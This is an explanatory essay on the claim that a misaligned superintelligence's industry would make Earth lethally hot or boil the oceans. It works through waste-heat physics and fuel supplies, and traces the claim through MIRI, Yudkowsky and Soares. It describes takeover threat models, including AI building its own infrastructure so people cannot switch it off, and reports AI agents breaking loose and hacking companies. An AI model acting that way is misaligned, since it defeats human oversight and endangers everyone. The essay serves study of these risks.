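# The claim that a misaligned AI's industry would boil the oceans, and the objections to it

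## What the claim is and the physics behind it

Some writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence use the phrase "boiling the oceans" for one way an advanced AI might make Earth unlivable without setting out to do so. They have in mind a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that is far more capable than people at almost every task and whose aims differ from those its makers intended. Suppose that such AIs complete a takeover, so that they hold effectively all power over what happens on Earth, and that they are indifferent to people, not caring either way whether anyone lives. Because nearly any large aim goes better with more energy and computing, the AIs would begin a rapid industrial expansion, with factories, power plants and computers that build more of themselves, usually powered by fusion reactors. The energy these machines use turns into heat, and enough of them running on Earth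 would make the planet too hot to live on or, in the strongest wording, boil the oceans.

*The Problem* (2024), a position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes human extinction as the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, and overheating is one route to that outcome. The thermal argument does not depend on an AI's motives. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Shulman describes a vast economy of robots and computers that may still serve human customers. The charity's summary identifies the release of waste heat as the physical limit on Earth that is hardest to engineer around. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* explains why such a remote limit could matter. Once robot factories make more robots, the stock of physical labour could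 eventually double in days or weeks.

### From energy use to waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use eventually turns into heat, which this debate calls waste heat. In a data centre, for example, practically all the electricity supplied leaves as heat in warm air or water, because the finished computation holds almost no energy. Friction turns a motor's work into heat, and a lamp's light becomes heat when a wall absorbs it. Some energy stays stored in smelted metal or leaves with a rocket or a radio signal, but these are small shares of what an industry consumes.

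The fullest treatment of the planetary consequences is *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), in which two astrobiologists examine how long any technological species could keep growing on one planet. A power plant that takes in energy E and turns a fraction η of it into useful work gives off the rest at once as heat, Q = (1 − η)E. For an engine that runs between a hot source at temperature T_H and a cold sink at T_C, η cannot exceed 1 − T_C/T_H, so some loss is unavoidable. Across present-day society, these losses come to roughly half of all energy or more. The useful work then degrades into heat as well, so Balbi and Lingam set waste heat roughly equal to total energy consumption. They add that cutting the heat by a factor of ten would change their results only modestly, because an exponentially growing economy makes up a factor of ten in a little over three doublings.

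Better engineering does not avoid this. A more efficient chip performs more computation per joule, but each joule still ends up as heat. The planet's heating depends on the total power in use, and an AI that wants as much computing as it can get would presumably use any efficiency gains to compute more.

A power station passes its heat to a river or the air, but Earth is surrounded by a near-vacuum, so it cannot lose heat by conduction or convection. It loses almost all its heat as infrared radiation. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power radiated from each square metre is proportional to the fourth power of absolute temperature. When something adds heat at the surface, Earth warms until the extra radiation matches the extra heat.

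### The heat balance and a worked example

In its simplest form the balance is

T = (j/σ)^(1/4)

where T is the temperature in kelvin (K), the scale that starts at absolute zero and puts the freezing point of water at 273; j is the power that each square metre must radiate, averaged over the whole globe, in watts per square metre; and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67×10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴. To find j, add the sunlight that Earth absorbs to the waste heat that its inhabitants produce, and divide by Earth's surface area, 5.1×10¹⁴ m².

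Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, about 1.2×10¹⁷ W. That makes j about 235 W/m² and T about 254 K (−19 °C). The real surface averages 288 K (15 °C), some 34 degrees warmer, because of the greenhouse effect, which the simple formula omits. Gases in the air absorb infrared from the ground and send part of it back down.

Balbi and Lingam repair this with one extra factor. They write j = τσT⁴, where τ is the effective share of the ground's radiation that gets away, about 0.6 for Earth today. If τ stays fixed, it cancels when one compares the heated planet with the present one, and what remains is

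T = T₀ × (1 + W/S)^(1/4)

with T₀ the present surface temperature of 288 K, W the waste heat and S the absorbed sunlight.

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 19 terawatts (1.9×10¹³ W), or about 0.04 W/m² averaged over the globe. For comparison, Balbi and Lingam quote a figure of 2.7 W/m² for the warming effect of the greenhouse gases that people have added. For 19 terawatts, the formula gives a rise in mean temperature of roughly a hundredth of a degree. Waste heat is not part of today's climate problem, except locally in large cities.

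If energy use grew a thousandfold, W would be 1.9×10¹⁶ W, which is 16 per cent of the absorbed sunlight. The fourth root of 1.16 is about 1.037, and 288 K times 1.037 is just under 299 K, a warming of nearly 11 K. Starting from the bare 254 K gives a warming of 9.5 K, so "roughly 10 K" is a fair round figure either way.

At a mean surface temperature of 100 °C, Earth would radiate (373/288)⁴, or 2.81, times as much heat as it does now. To sustain that temperature, waste heat would have to equal 1.81 times the absorbed sunlight, or about 2.2×10¹⁷ W, which is roughly 11,000 times present energy use.

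*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses the name "Kelvin Limit" for the point at which waste heat brings the surface to 373 K, and its figures put this at a larger multiple, about 22,000 times today's consumption. The multiple is larger because the paper starts from Earth's bare radiating temperature of about 255 K, which leaves out the greenhouse effect and so overstates how much the planet would have to warm to reach 373 K. Starting from the actual surface temperature halves the answer, so exponential growth would reach the limit one doubling earlier.

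Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against climate simulations of the heat that industry might release over the continental United States and western Europe by 2100. For 1.2 W/m² of waste heat, the formula gave a warming of 0.36 K and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. The formula's result was about a fifth to a third too low, which is reasonably close for such a simple calculation. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, and this feedback lowers every threshold given here.

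The balance gives the temperature at which Earth would settle, but the sea takes time to warm. At a thousand times present energy use, the top hundred metres of the ocean would need at least two or three years to warm by 10 K, even if none of the added heat escaped in that time. The deep ocean would need many decades. The formula also assumes that heat leaves at ordinary surface temperatures. A radiator at 600 K sheds about nineteen times as much heat per square metre as the ground does, so very hot radiators could in principle send out some of the heat and keep Earth cooler. But pumping heat from 300 K to 600 K takes at least one joule of work for every joule removed from the cooler side, and the air would absorb part of the radiation.

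### Three meanings of "boiling the oceans"

The phrase covers three physical conditions that lie very far apart.

The mildest outcome is lethal warming, which would make Earth unlivable for unprotected people at temperatures far below the boiling point of water. Balbi and Lingam collect several estimates of how much warming that would take. Work on heat stress suggests that a rise of about 12 K would make large parts of the world uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals, because a body in hot, humid air can no longer shed its own heat. Models of how extinctions spread through food webs suggest that a rapid rise of about 6 K could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. This second estimate depends much more on modelling choices, and it bears on human survival indirectly, through everything people eat.

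Nachtrieb and Smith do their calculation for the surface boiling point, a mean surface temperature of about 100 °C. A planet enters what planetary scientists call a moist greenhouse at a lower temperature, around 330 K (57 °C), give or take 10 degrees. Large amounts of water vapour then reach the upper atmosphere and the planet gradually loses its water to space, so an ocean can eventually disappear without ever boiling.

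Putting these temperatures into the balance, without feedbacks, gives the following figures.

| Condition | Mean surface temperature | Waste heat needed | Multiple of today's energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible collapse of biodiversity (+6 K) | 294 K (21 °C) | 1.0×10¹⁶ W | about 540 |
| Severe heat stress over much of the world (+12 K) | 300 K (27 °C) | 2.1×10¹⁶ W | about 1,100 |
| Moist greenhouse (+42 K) | 330 K (57 °C) | 8.7×10¹⁶ W | about 4,600 |
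| Surface boiling point (+85 K) | 373 K (100 °C) | 2.2×10¹⁷ W | about 11,000 |

A rough figure from Shulman's interview agrees with the upper rows. He puts the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2×10¹⁷ W and treats using 5 or 10 per cent of it, or 1 to 2×10¹⁶ W, as close to the most that Earth could sustain.

Ocean loss, the oceans turned wholly to vapour, is the literal sense of the phrase, and it is a question of total energy before it is a question of temperature. Nachtrieb and Smith give the volume of seawater as 1.386×10⁹ cubic kilometres, which has a mass of about 1.4×10²¹ kg. Warming a kilogram of it from a few degrees to 100 °C takes about 0.4 megajoules, and evaporating it takes a further 2.26. Multiplied out, the whole ocean needs about 3.7×10²⁷ J. (This is a round figure. As steam accumulates, the pressure climbs and the boiling point climbs with it, so the real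 path would be messier, but the order of magnitude holds.)

At its present rate, human industry would need about six million years to release enough energy to vaporise the oceans. The 2.2×10¹⁷ W that holds the surface at 100 °C would take more than five hundred years, and would succeed only if none of the heat escaped to space. Vaporising the oceans within a year would take at least 1.2×10²⁰ W, about six million times what humanity uses now.

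Earth would therefore still have its oceans when its surface first reached 100 °C, though no people would have survived. The air would carry about one extra atmosphere of steam, equivalent to a layer of water ten metres deep, and the sea is nearly four kilometres deep on average.

"Boil the oceans" is easily misunderstood because people use it for such different conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and is among the best-known proponents of the wider argument, told a podcast that if fusion plants and computing centres expanded unchecked, "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense", according to *Forget woke chatbots*, a news report on the episode. Lethal warming would be enough to do that. But a listener who already knows the slogan may hear a forecast of ocean loss, work out the energy required, and reject the claim as wild exaggeration. A speaker may also defend the weaker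 claim of lethal warming with sound physics and leave an audience believing that the oceans are about to disappear.

Technical writing makes the same mistake. In *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), Nachtrieb and Smith describe 373 K as the threshold at which the planet "becomes physically uninhabitable". A planet that hot is uninhabitable, but the threshold is misleading because, as David Rosenthal points out in a blog post on the paper, people would be unable to live on Earth long before its surface reached that temperature. On the table's figures, severe heat stress begins at about a tenth of the power needed to heat the surface to boiling point. Lethal warming is the sense of the claim that matters for human survival, and it is far easier to defend than the literal one.

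### Why the scenario names fusion

How much a watt of electricity heats the planet depends on its source. Fusion, fission and burning coal release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei or chemical bonds, and all of that energy becomes new heat. A solar panel on the ground mostly intercepts light that would have warmed the ground anyway. The panel turns some of that light into electricity, which becomes heat somewhere else, so the planet's total heat barely changes.

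Solar panels add heat to Earth only because they are darker than the surface they cover and so reflect less sunlight back to space. Balbi and Lingam express the added heat as Q_s = P(A − A_s)/(1 − A_s), where P is the solar power the panels absorb, A is the planet's reflectivity (0.3) and A_s is the panels' reflectivity. A perfectly black panel adds 0.3 watts of heat for every watt it absorbs. A panel that converts a fifth of its light to electricity needs five times the area of one that converts all of it for the same output, so by this formula it adds about 1.5 watts of heat per watt of electricity. A fusion plant with the 40 per cent efficiency of a good steam plant would add 2.5 watts.

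The more important difference is that there is a limit to how much ground-based solar power can heat the Earth. Perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels covering the entire globe, seas included, would collect about 1.7×10¹⁷ W, some 9,000 times present energy use. Earth would then absorb all the sunlight that reaches it instead of 70 per cent, and the surface would settle at about 315 K (42 °C), 27 K warmer than now. That is well into lethal warming, but without feedbacks, ground-based solar power could not heat the surface any further, let alone to 100 °C, because there would be no more sunlight to collect.

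Fossil fuels and uranium fail because they would run out. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that all remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium hold about 644,000 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ J). The world now uses 633 exajoules a year, so at a thousand times that rate the entire stock would last about one year. Breeder reactors, which use far more of the energy in uranium, would make it last somewhat longer. Fusion could run on the heavy hydrogen in seawater, which holds thousands of times the energy that ocean loss requires. An industry running on fusion would reach the limit on shedding heat long before it ran out of fuel, which is why the scenario calls for fusion.

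A fast-growing industry might not choose fusion. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* concludes that solar panels are the energy source that could multiply fastest once AI does the work. Thin, short-lived panels could generate as much energy as was used to make them within days or weeks. Binder writes that fusion "remains speculative", and it would probably need large plants that take a long time to build. Panels over all of Earth's land would yield about 6×10¹⁵ W, roughly 300 times present energy use. If every watt of that were new heat, the planet would warm by about 3.5 K, which is serious but below the thresholds in the table. Waste heat from an expansion that ran only on ground-based solar power would therefore be unlikely to kill people directly, so the scenario needs either fusion or energy from outside Earth.

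Such a supply could come from orbit. Balbi and Lingam note that mirrors or panels in space could send additional solar energy to the surface, and that this energy would warm Earth just as a reactor's does, because the planet would not otherwise have received it. Machines release heat where they use energy, regardless of where it was collected, so an AI that built its power stations in space but kept its computers on the ground would run into the same limit.

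## Who has made the claim, and in what words

Very few people who have made this claim in public have explained the physics behind it. Most state it in a sentence or two, within a much longer argument that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, and they do not all have the same condition in mind.

Even people close to the debate are unsure where the phrase came from. A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk has taken place, noticed that people sometimes talk about advanced AIs boiling the oceans. The contributor assumed they had a specific model of energy and heat in mind, and asked for an explanation and a source. One person who replied knew of no existing citation, but explained that the fusion fuel on Earth holds enough energy to boil the oceans, or at least to make the planet uninhabitable for people living as they do now. This answer covers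 both ocean loss and lethal warming. The same person did not expect an AI to do it, because it would gain so little time. Other replies offered calculations, one based on the heat balance and another on the power density of nanotechnology. The heat balance calculation uses world energy consumption for 2023, so the exchange is very unlikely to be older than 2024.

### Relatives of the claim before 2024

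Two parts of the claim, self-replication and planetary waste heat, are much older. Both appear in "Some Limits to Global Ecophagy", a 2000 paper by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas on how quickly self-replicating machines could consume the living world. Freitas argued that machines that copied themselves faster would run hotter, and that the warming would reveal them while people still had time to respond. Unlike in the later claim, the heat helps humanity, and the machines are runaway robots with no superintelligence behind them.

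People were also describing superintelligence as a danger to the whole biosphere before the talk of fusion plants began. Salon's *Would artificial superintelligence lead to the end of life on Earth?* (2022) calls the risk fundamentally "an environmental risk" that, like climate change, could harm every creature on the planet. The writer wanted a protest movement against it modeled on the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The article's claim is about how much would die, and it is compatible with almost any cause of death.

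The image of boiling seas was also circulating without any reference to AI. In February 2023 the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, in *I recently learned that waste heat will boil the oceans* (2023), told a large YouTube audience that this would happen in about 400 years. Growth in energy use of about 2.3 per cent a year would give that figure. Energy use would multiply by roughly ten each century, and after four centuries it would be near the 11,000 times today's level that would hold Earth's surface at 100 °C. The forecast therefore refers to the surface boiling point, and it assumes that ordinary economic growth continues for centuries. The AI version keeps the physics but replaces the slow growth with machines that build more of themselves.

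The two lines of thought met that same year, when Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published a post called *But why would the AI kill us?* The discussion under it was partly about how little an AI would have to give up to leave people alive.

### MIRI's statement and the book

MIRI's position statement *The Problem*, published on its website in December 2024, is the first of the dated statements to link extinction explicitly to heat. MIRI posted it to LessWrong on 5 August 2025, with Yudkowsky and Soares among the named authors. *The Problem* gives three reasons why a superintelligence with the wrong goals would wipe people out. The first is that the AI could find other uses for the matter and energy in human beings and the things they live on. The second is that humans are potential rivals, if only because they could build another superintelligence. The third, headed "Infrastructure proliferation",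 applies even to an AI too powerful to regard people as a threat. If such an AI thinks at superhuman speed and its machinery multiplies exponentially, MIRI writes, "the Earth could easily become uninhabitable within a few months", because its engineering projects would give off "waste products and heat".

MIRI does not mention oceans in the passage, and it blames pollution as well as heat. It writes that Earth would become inhospitable to "biological life". Taken literally, that would require extreme conditions, since some microbes grow at temperatures above 100 °C. In context, the statement is about lethal warming.

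It is harder to tell how firmly MIRI means the claim about heat. MIRI openly forecasts human extinction, but it presents the heat as one way that could happen, and a few lines later it adds that nobody can currently predict exactly what a superintelligence would do. MIRI compares possible AI goals to lottery tickets, nearly all of them losing ones for humanity, so not knowing which ticket will come up is no reason for hope. On this view, the overheated planet is an example of what a losing ticket could lead to.

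Readers on LessWrong challenged the statement's confidence in the comments under MIRI's post. One critic complained that the argument relies throughout on a very fast takeoff, meaning a very short interval between AIs that roughly match people and AIs that far surpass them. Another participant conceded that a passage on how quickly AIs overtake people was "decidedly hyperbolic" and discussed rewriting it. Neither comment was about heat, but "within a few months" also assumes a very fast takeoff, because it requires an AI that already thinks and builds far faster than any human industry.

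The wording became much more extreme in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. The book's ninth chapter ends a story in which a superintelligence pushes its technology to the limits of physics. On the book's website, under the question *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list the chapter's speculative technologies, including artificial versions of the cell's protein factories, computers powered by an entire star, and "Boiling the oceans as coolant".

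In MIRI's position statement the heat is a by-product, whereas in the book the AI uses the sea as a "coolant", much as a power station uses a river. Seawater takes up heat as it warms and evaporates, so an industry that produced heat faster than Earth could radiate it might keep running for as long as the water lasted. Unlike a river, the ocean could only store the heat, because the steam would stay in the atmosphere, and the cooling would stop once all the water had turned to vapour. This would be ocean loss, the literal sense of "boil the oceans".

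The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists Freitas's 2000 paper as further reading for the entry. The paper is a reasonable reference for machines that consume a planet's ecosystems, but Freitas was asking how fast they could do so before heat slowed them down or made them detectable. It provides little of what a model of boiling oceans would need.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the ending of the chapter's story their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". They consider the particular technologies "all speculative, in a sense" and hard to predict, but think it much easier to predict that a superintelligence would operate somewhere near the physical limits. The chapter is there partly to convey scale, and they add that it does not really matter how close to those limits an AI could get. The boiling oceans are therefore an illustration, though one they think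 could well come true, and a critic who showed that boiling the oceans is a poor way to cool machines would not have refuted the forecast of extinction.

The obvious reply is that an AI with a whole universe available might leave Earth alone. The book answers it elsewhere, in chapter 5, *Its Favorite Things*, whose resource page lists it among the questions the chapter takes up.

### The interviews of 2025

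The book's publicity brought the claim to a far larger audience, though the spoken version was closer to its earlier, milder form. In September 2025, Yudkowsky said on Hard Fork, a New York Times technology podcast, that "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense." He applied the word "literal" to the people, not to the sea. His remark was also conditional on an AI continuing to build with nothing to stop it, and he didn't say in it how probable that was.

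Soares often made the wider case without describing a physical mechanism. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, an interview released on 16 October 2025, Spencer Greenberg asked him for the basic argument. Soares answered that very capable AIs would rearrange the world for purposes of their own and "we die as a side effect". When Greenberg restated this as a risk that such AIs might kill people, Soares replied that "might" was too weak, since an AI that cared nothing for people and used the world's resources for its own ends would tend to kill them. This argument from indifference doesn't depend on waste heat, so rejecting the thermal scenario would not answer it.

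Nine days later Yudkowsky again included overheating among the dangers, in a long interview with the podcaster Chris Williamson, Modern Wisdom's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025). A published summary of the interview lists three paths to extinction. In the first, an AI's factories build more factories until they overheat the planet or block out the Sun, killing people as a side effect. In the second, the AI burns living matter for a quick gain in energy or uses people's atoms to build things. In the third, it kills people because they might use nuclear weapons or build a rival. MIRI's 2024 position statement gave the same three reasons but put the side effects of industry last.

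The first path has two opposite outcomes: factories could overheat Earth, or machinery in space could block the Sun and leave Earth dark and eventually frozen. Other writing covers the second outcome, including the essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which discusses what happens to Earth's share of sunlight once an AI is trying to capture all of it. Both outcomes involve an industry so large that Earth's temperature depends on what it does, and someone who offers both as routes to the same end is plainly not predicting a particular climate.

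In the same conversation, Yudkowsky distinguished predicting the outcome from predicting how it would come about. A LessWrong thread, *foyle's shortform*, includes quotations that an AI extracted from the transcript. In them Yudkowsky grants that the future is hard to predict, but says that if anyone builds a superintelligence by anything like current methods, everyone will die, and calls this "a pretty firm prediction." Yudkowsky also expects such an AI to build its own infrastructure so that it doesn't depend on data centres that people could switch off. This would give the AI a reason to start building, which the thermal scenario requires.

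In date order, with Hossenfelder's forecast included for comparison, the statements look like this:

| Date | Who | Short wording | Sense | Forecast or illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Hossenfelder | Waste heat boils the oceans in about 400 years | Surface boiling point | Projection of ordinary growth, without AI |
| 2024 or later | An answer on LessWrong | Enough fusion on Earth would boil the oceans or make Earth uninhabitable | Ocean loss and lethal warming | Physical possibility that the writer thinks unlikely |
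| December 2024 | MIRI | "waste products and heat" | Lethal warming | Example within a forecast of extinction |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | "Boiling the oceans as coolant" | Ocean loss | Illustration, within a story the authors call their best guess |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky on Hard Fork | People "get cooked" | Lethal warming | Conditional forecast |
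| October 2025 | Yudkowsky on Modern Wisdom | Factories overheat the planet | Lethal warming | One of three routes within a forecast of extinction |

Within a few weeks, while promoting a single book, Yudkowsky said both that AI will make Earth too hot for people and that it will boil the oceans. The claims are consistent, since a planet losing its oceans would become lethally hot early on, and it is fair to report him as saying either. But boiling the oceans would take thousands of times as much energy.

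### How the image travelled

Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that the original book was an instant bestseller, that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and that Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress. The Guardian's review opened with the image of boiling oceans, so many readers encountered the most extreme version of the scenario before the argument it was meant to illustrate.

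Reviewers who knew the field emphasised the death toll rather than the boiling oceans. *Book Review*, a long and largely favourable review on LessWrong, warns readers that the book's authors "mean this very literally" when they say in the title that "everyone dies". The reviewer's only change would be to add "probably" before "dies". On this reading, the literal claim is that everyone dies, and a reader can accept it without believing that the oceans would boil.

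By the time the book came out, the phrase already had another meaning. In July 2024 the left-wing technology podcast This Machine Kills released an episode called *How AI is Boiling the Oceans*, about the electricity that data centres consume and the fossil fuels that supply much of it. The episode also discusses fusion, which is what heats the planet in the takeover scenario. Microsoft and its nuclear partners were saying that they expected to harness fusion by 2028. The hosts call this prediction "totally unserious and fantastical", a distraction from the gas and coal that AI was running on, and they see it as a promise that lets companies go on heating the planet with fossil fuels.

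A month after the book appeared, the journalist Delaney Nolan did the same in a Nation article, *AI Is Going to Kill Everyone You Love. The Surprise Is How* (2025), whose headline echoes the book's title. According to the subheading, readers should fear not hostile robots but "the heat they'll generate". Nolan's example is a data centre that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana. It will draw 2.3 gigawatts, twice what New Orleans uses on its hottest days, and the local utility is building three gas plants to supply it, which should run for 30 years. Nolan also reports that the electricity data centres use is about 48 per cent more carbon-intensive than the American average, and describes neighbours in Louisiana who have died of heat.

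This is a claim about carbon dioxide. The waste heat from Meta's site would be almost undetectable on a planetary scale, because 2.3 gigawatts is about one eight-thousandth of the power humanity already uses, and all of that power warms Earth by roughly a hundredth of a degree. The emissions matter because carbon dioxide goes on trapping heat for centuries after a gas plant has shut down, whereas waste heat stops accumulating when the machines stop. The two claims also call for opposite remedies. Running data centres on fusion would remove most of Nolan's complaint about emissions, but in the takeover scenario cheap, abundant fusion power is what makes lethal warming possible.

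Nolan's warning concerns power plants that companies are building now, and it does not depend on superintelligence or a takeover. It is much better supported than Yudkowsky's claim, but it is not evidence for that claim. A reader who has seen both headlines could easily conclude that today's data centres are the first stage of the process Yudkowsky describes, which is true only if industry later grows about a thousandfold.

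In September 2026, a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic set off weeks of public alarm about extinction, and six academics responded in Tech Policy Press. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) call claims of an imminent apocalypse "spurious" and regard the reckless construction of data centres in the race for advanced AI as the bigger threat. Like Nolan, they write as if attention to climate change and attention to AI takeover came at each other's expense.

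In 2026, new statements of the thermal claim came mainly from people other than those who had made it known. The clearest example is Nachtrieb and Smith's papers on the Kelvin Limit. Their calculation assumes only that energy use grows exponentially, whatever the aims of the AIs driving that growth. Yudkowsky and colleagues had newer material, in events that sceptics can look up, as they cannot with an industry that does not yet exist. Their post for the anniversary of their book recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and were hacking other companies by July.

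Shahin Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, objects to this lack of detail in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. Kaveh complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and then cover the killing in "two or three vague paragraphs". The main target is *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone by 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. The motive there is land rather than heat, but the complaint fits the thermal claim at least as well. MIRI gave that claim one sentence, and the book's website has only a list entry and a reference to a paper on a related subject.

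MIRI defends this brevity with an analogy to chess. Someone playing Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can be sure of losing without being able to predict the moves. Kaveh thinks the comparison fails because the physical world is not a chessboard. Hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and a coordinated operation on that scale would be hard to hide. This is open to dispute as an objection to extinction in general, since a pathogen attack would require moving little material. It has more force against the claim about heat, because dangerous heating would require mining the metal, building the power plants and running them first.

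## The argument from an indifferent AI to a lethal Earth, premise by premise

Nobody who makes the claim has set it out in public as a step-by-step argument. Written in full, it needs six premises:

1. Earth holds enough fuel to heat itself to a lethal temperature.
2. The AI wants energy and computing quickly, and its appetite has no low ceiling.
3. It can build that much industry on Earth.
4. Heat is the limit that growth meets, and machines tolerate more of it than people do.
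5. The growth happens on Earth and not elsewhere.
6. Nobody with the power to protect people uses it.

If all six premises hold, lethal warming follows from the heat balance. This section uses 2.1×10¹⁶ W of waste heat, about 1,100 times present energy use, as the benchmark for "that much industry" and calls it the lethal level. It would warm the planet by 12 K and bring severe heat stress to much of the world. Premises 5 and 6 concern where an AI would choose to build and whether anyone able to stop it would choose to. They draw the strongest objections and need separate discussion. The other four come first, because an AI's choice of site would hardly matter if it could not or would not build on this scale.

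### Premise 1: there is enough fuel

Seawater contains about 4.6×10¹⁶ kg of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Nachtrieb and Smith base their estimate of its energy on a chain of reactions that turns six deuterium nuclei into two helium nuclei, two protons and two neutrons. For the whole ocean, this comes to 1.6×10³¹ J. Vaporising the ocean takes about 3.7×10²⁷ J, so one part in 4,300 of its deuterium could supply enough energy. An industry at the lethal level would burn about 60 kg of deuterium a second. With perfect extraction, it could get that from 1,900 cubic metres of seawater a second, which is less than the flow of the Rhine.

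The obvious objection is that nobody can burn this fuel in a power station. As of late 2026 no power station runs on fusion, and Nachtrieb and Smith's April 2026 inventory of energy resources lists current production for coal, oil, gas and uranium but none for deuterium. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (2021) reports that the main types of magnetic reactor had produced far less energy than their heating systems consumed. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more fusion energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers delivered to it, but the lasers drew roughly a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the fusion released.

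These machines are also designed for an easier fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium. According to *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024), burning deuterium alone takes conditions about a hundred times more demanding, although secondary reactions can narrow the gap. Tritium decays with a half-life of 12.3 years, so reactors have to make it from lithium. *Potential technosignature from anomalously low deuterium/hydrogen (D/H) in planetary water* (2024) examines whether astronomers could detect aliens by the deuterium missing from their oceans. Because of the need for lithium, it assumes that any long-lived fusion economy would end up burning deuterium alone.

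The easier kind of fusion needs lithium, but the lithium in seawater could keep industry at the lethal level for thousands of years. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* puts the energy available from that lithium at 75,000 trillion tonnes of oil equivalent, or 3.1×10²⁷ J. That is about five-sixths of the energy needed to boil away the oceans.

Fission might also supply enough energy, but published figures for its fuel seem to contradict each other. When someone in the LessWrong exchange about boiling the oceans asked whether ordinary nuclear power plants would be enough, the reply was that fission fuel holds only about ten times as much energy as fossil fuel reserves. Other estimates put the energy in the continental crust's uranium and thorium roughly level with that in all the sea's deuterium, which is tens of millions of times more than the figure in the reply.

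Both figures are defensible, because they count different uranium. *Response to 'Burden of proof'* (2017), a defence of renewable electricity, gives 7.6 million tonnes as the identified uranium that miners could recover at up to $260 a kilogram. An ordinary reactor gets about 40 gigawatt-hours of electricity from a tonne, so this stock could supply the world's electricity for only 13 years. Such a reactor splits roughly one uranium atom in 200, but a breeder reactor converts the common form of uranium into plutonium and can eventually split nearly all of it. In breeders, the same uranium would yield about 6×10²³ J, some 16 times the energy in fossil reserves, so "ten times" is about right for this stock. The far larger figure includes all the uranium and thorium in ordinary rock, where their concentration is a few parts per million, too low for the rock to count as ore.

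The physicist Bernard Cohen made the best-known case for the larger figure. In *Breeder reactors* (1983), he argued that breeders could supply all the world's energy for as long as the Sun lasts, about five billion years. In a later letter to *Physics Today*, he calculated that the uranium now dissolved in the sea could alone cover the world's electricity use for seven million years. Both estimates assume consumption at the level of his day. At the lethal level of consumption, the ocean's uranium would last about 550 years.

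| Fuel and how it is used | Energy | Time at the lethal level |
|---|---|---|
| Identified uranium, ordinary reactors | 3×10²¹ J | 2 days |
| Fossil fuel reserves | 4×10²² J | 3 weeks |
| Identified uranium, breeders | 6×10²³ J | 11 months |
| All remaining fossil resources | 6×10²³ J | 1 year |
| Uranium in seawater, breeders | 4×10²⁶ J | 550 years |
| Lithium in seawater, deuterium–tritium fusion | 3×10²⁷ J | 4,700 years |
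| Uranium and thorium in the continental crust, breeders | about 10³¹ J | 15 million years |
| Deuterium in seawater, deuterium fusion | 1.6×10³¹ J | 24 million years |

The fuel exists, but collecting it would be harder. Uranium makes up about three parts per billion of seawater, so to run at the lethal level an industry would have to extract all the uranium from about 80 million cubic metres of seawater a second, more than sixty times the flow of all the world's rivers. *Re-examining the Role of Nuclear Fusion in a Renewables-Based Energy Mix* (2021) cites an estimate that with contemporary methods, extracting fission fuel from seawater uses more energy than the fuel returns. Breeder reactors would greatly improve the return, but the industry would still have to process that much water.

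Rock is a better source of fuel. What is Nuclear's *Nuclear fuel will last us for 4 billion years* cites a 1959 paper in which the reactor physicist Alvin Weinberg showed that people could mine ordinary rock for uranium and thorium on about the same scale as they mined fossil fuels. Average rock near the surface holds about 13 grams of the two metals per tonne. Fuelling the lethal level would take some 640 billion tonnes of rock a year, about six times the mass of everything humanity now extracts. That would be an enormous undertaking, but not an absurd one for an industry that already uses a thousand times as much energy as humanity does today.

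The fuel premise is therefore the safest of the six. Lethal warming does not require fusion, since breeder reactors already exist and the rock to fuel them is plentiful. Fusion would make the fuel supply much simpler, and ocean loss would need either deuterium fusion or the fuel in a good part of the Earth's crust.

### Premise 2: the AI wants energy and computing, fast and without a low ceiling

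The case for this premise starts with the claim that even an AI that cared only about computation would have a use for matter and energy. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it would use them to build more hardware, cool overheating processors and launch probes to collect more of both. Humans likewise dig giant pit mines and make silage without any inborn love of copper or fermented grass, because these things lead to others that they do want.

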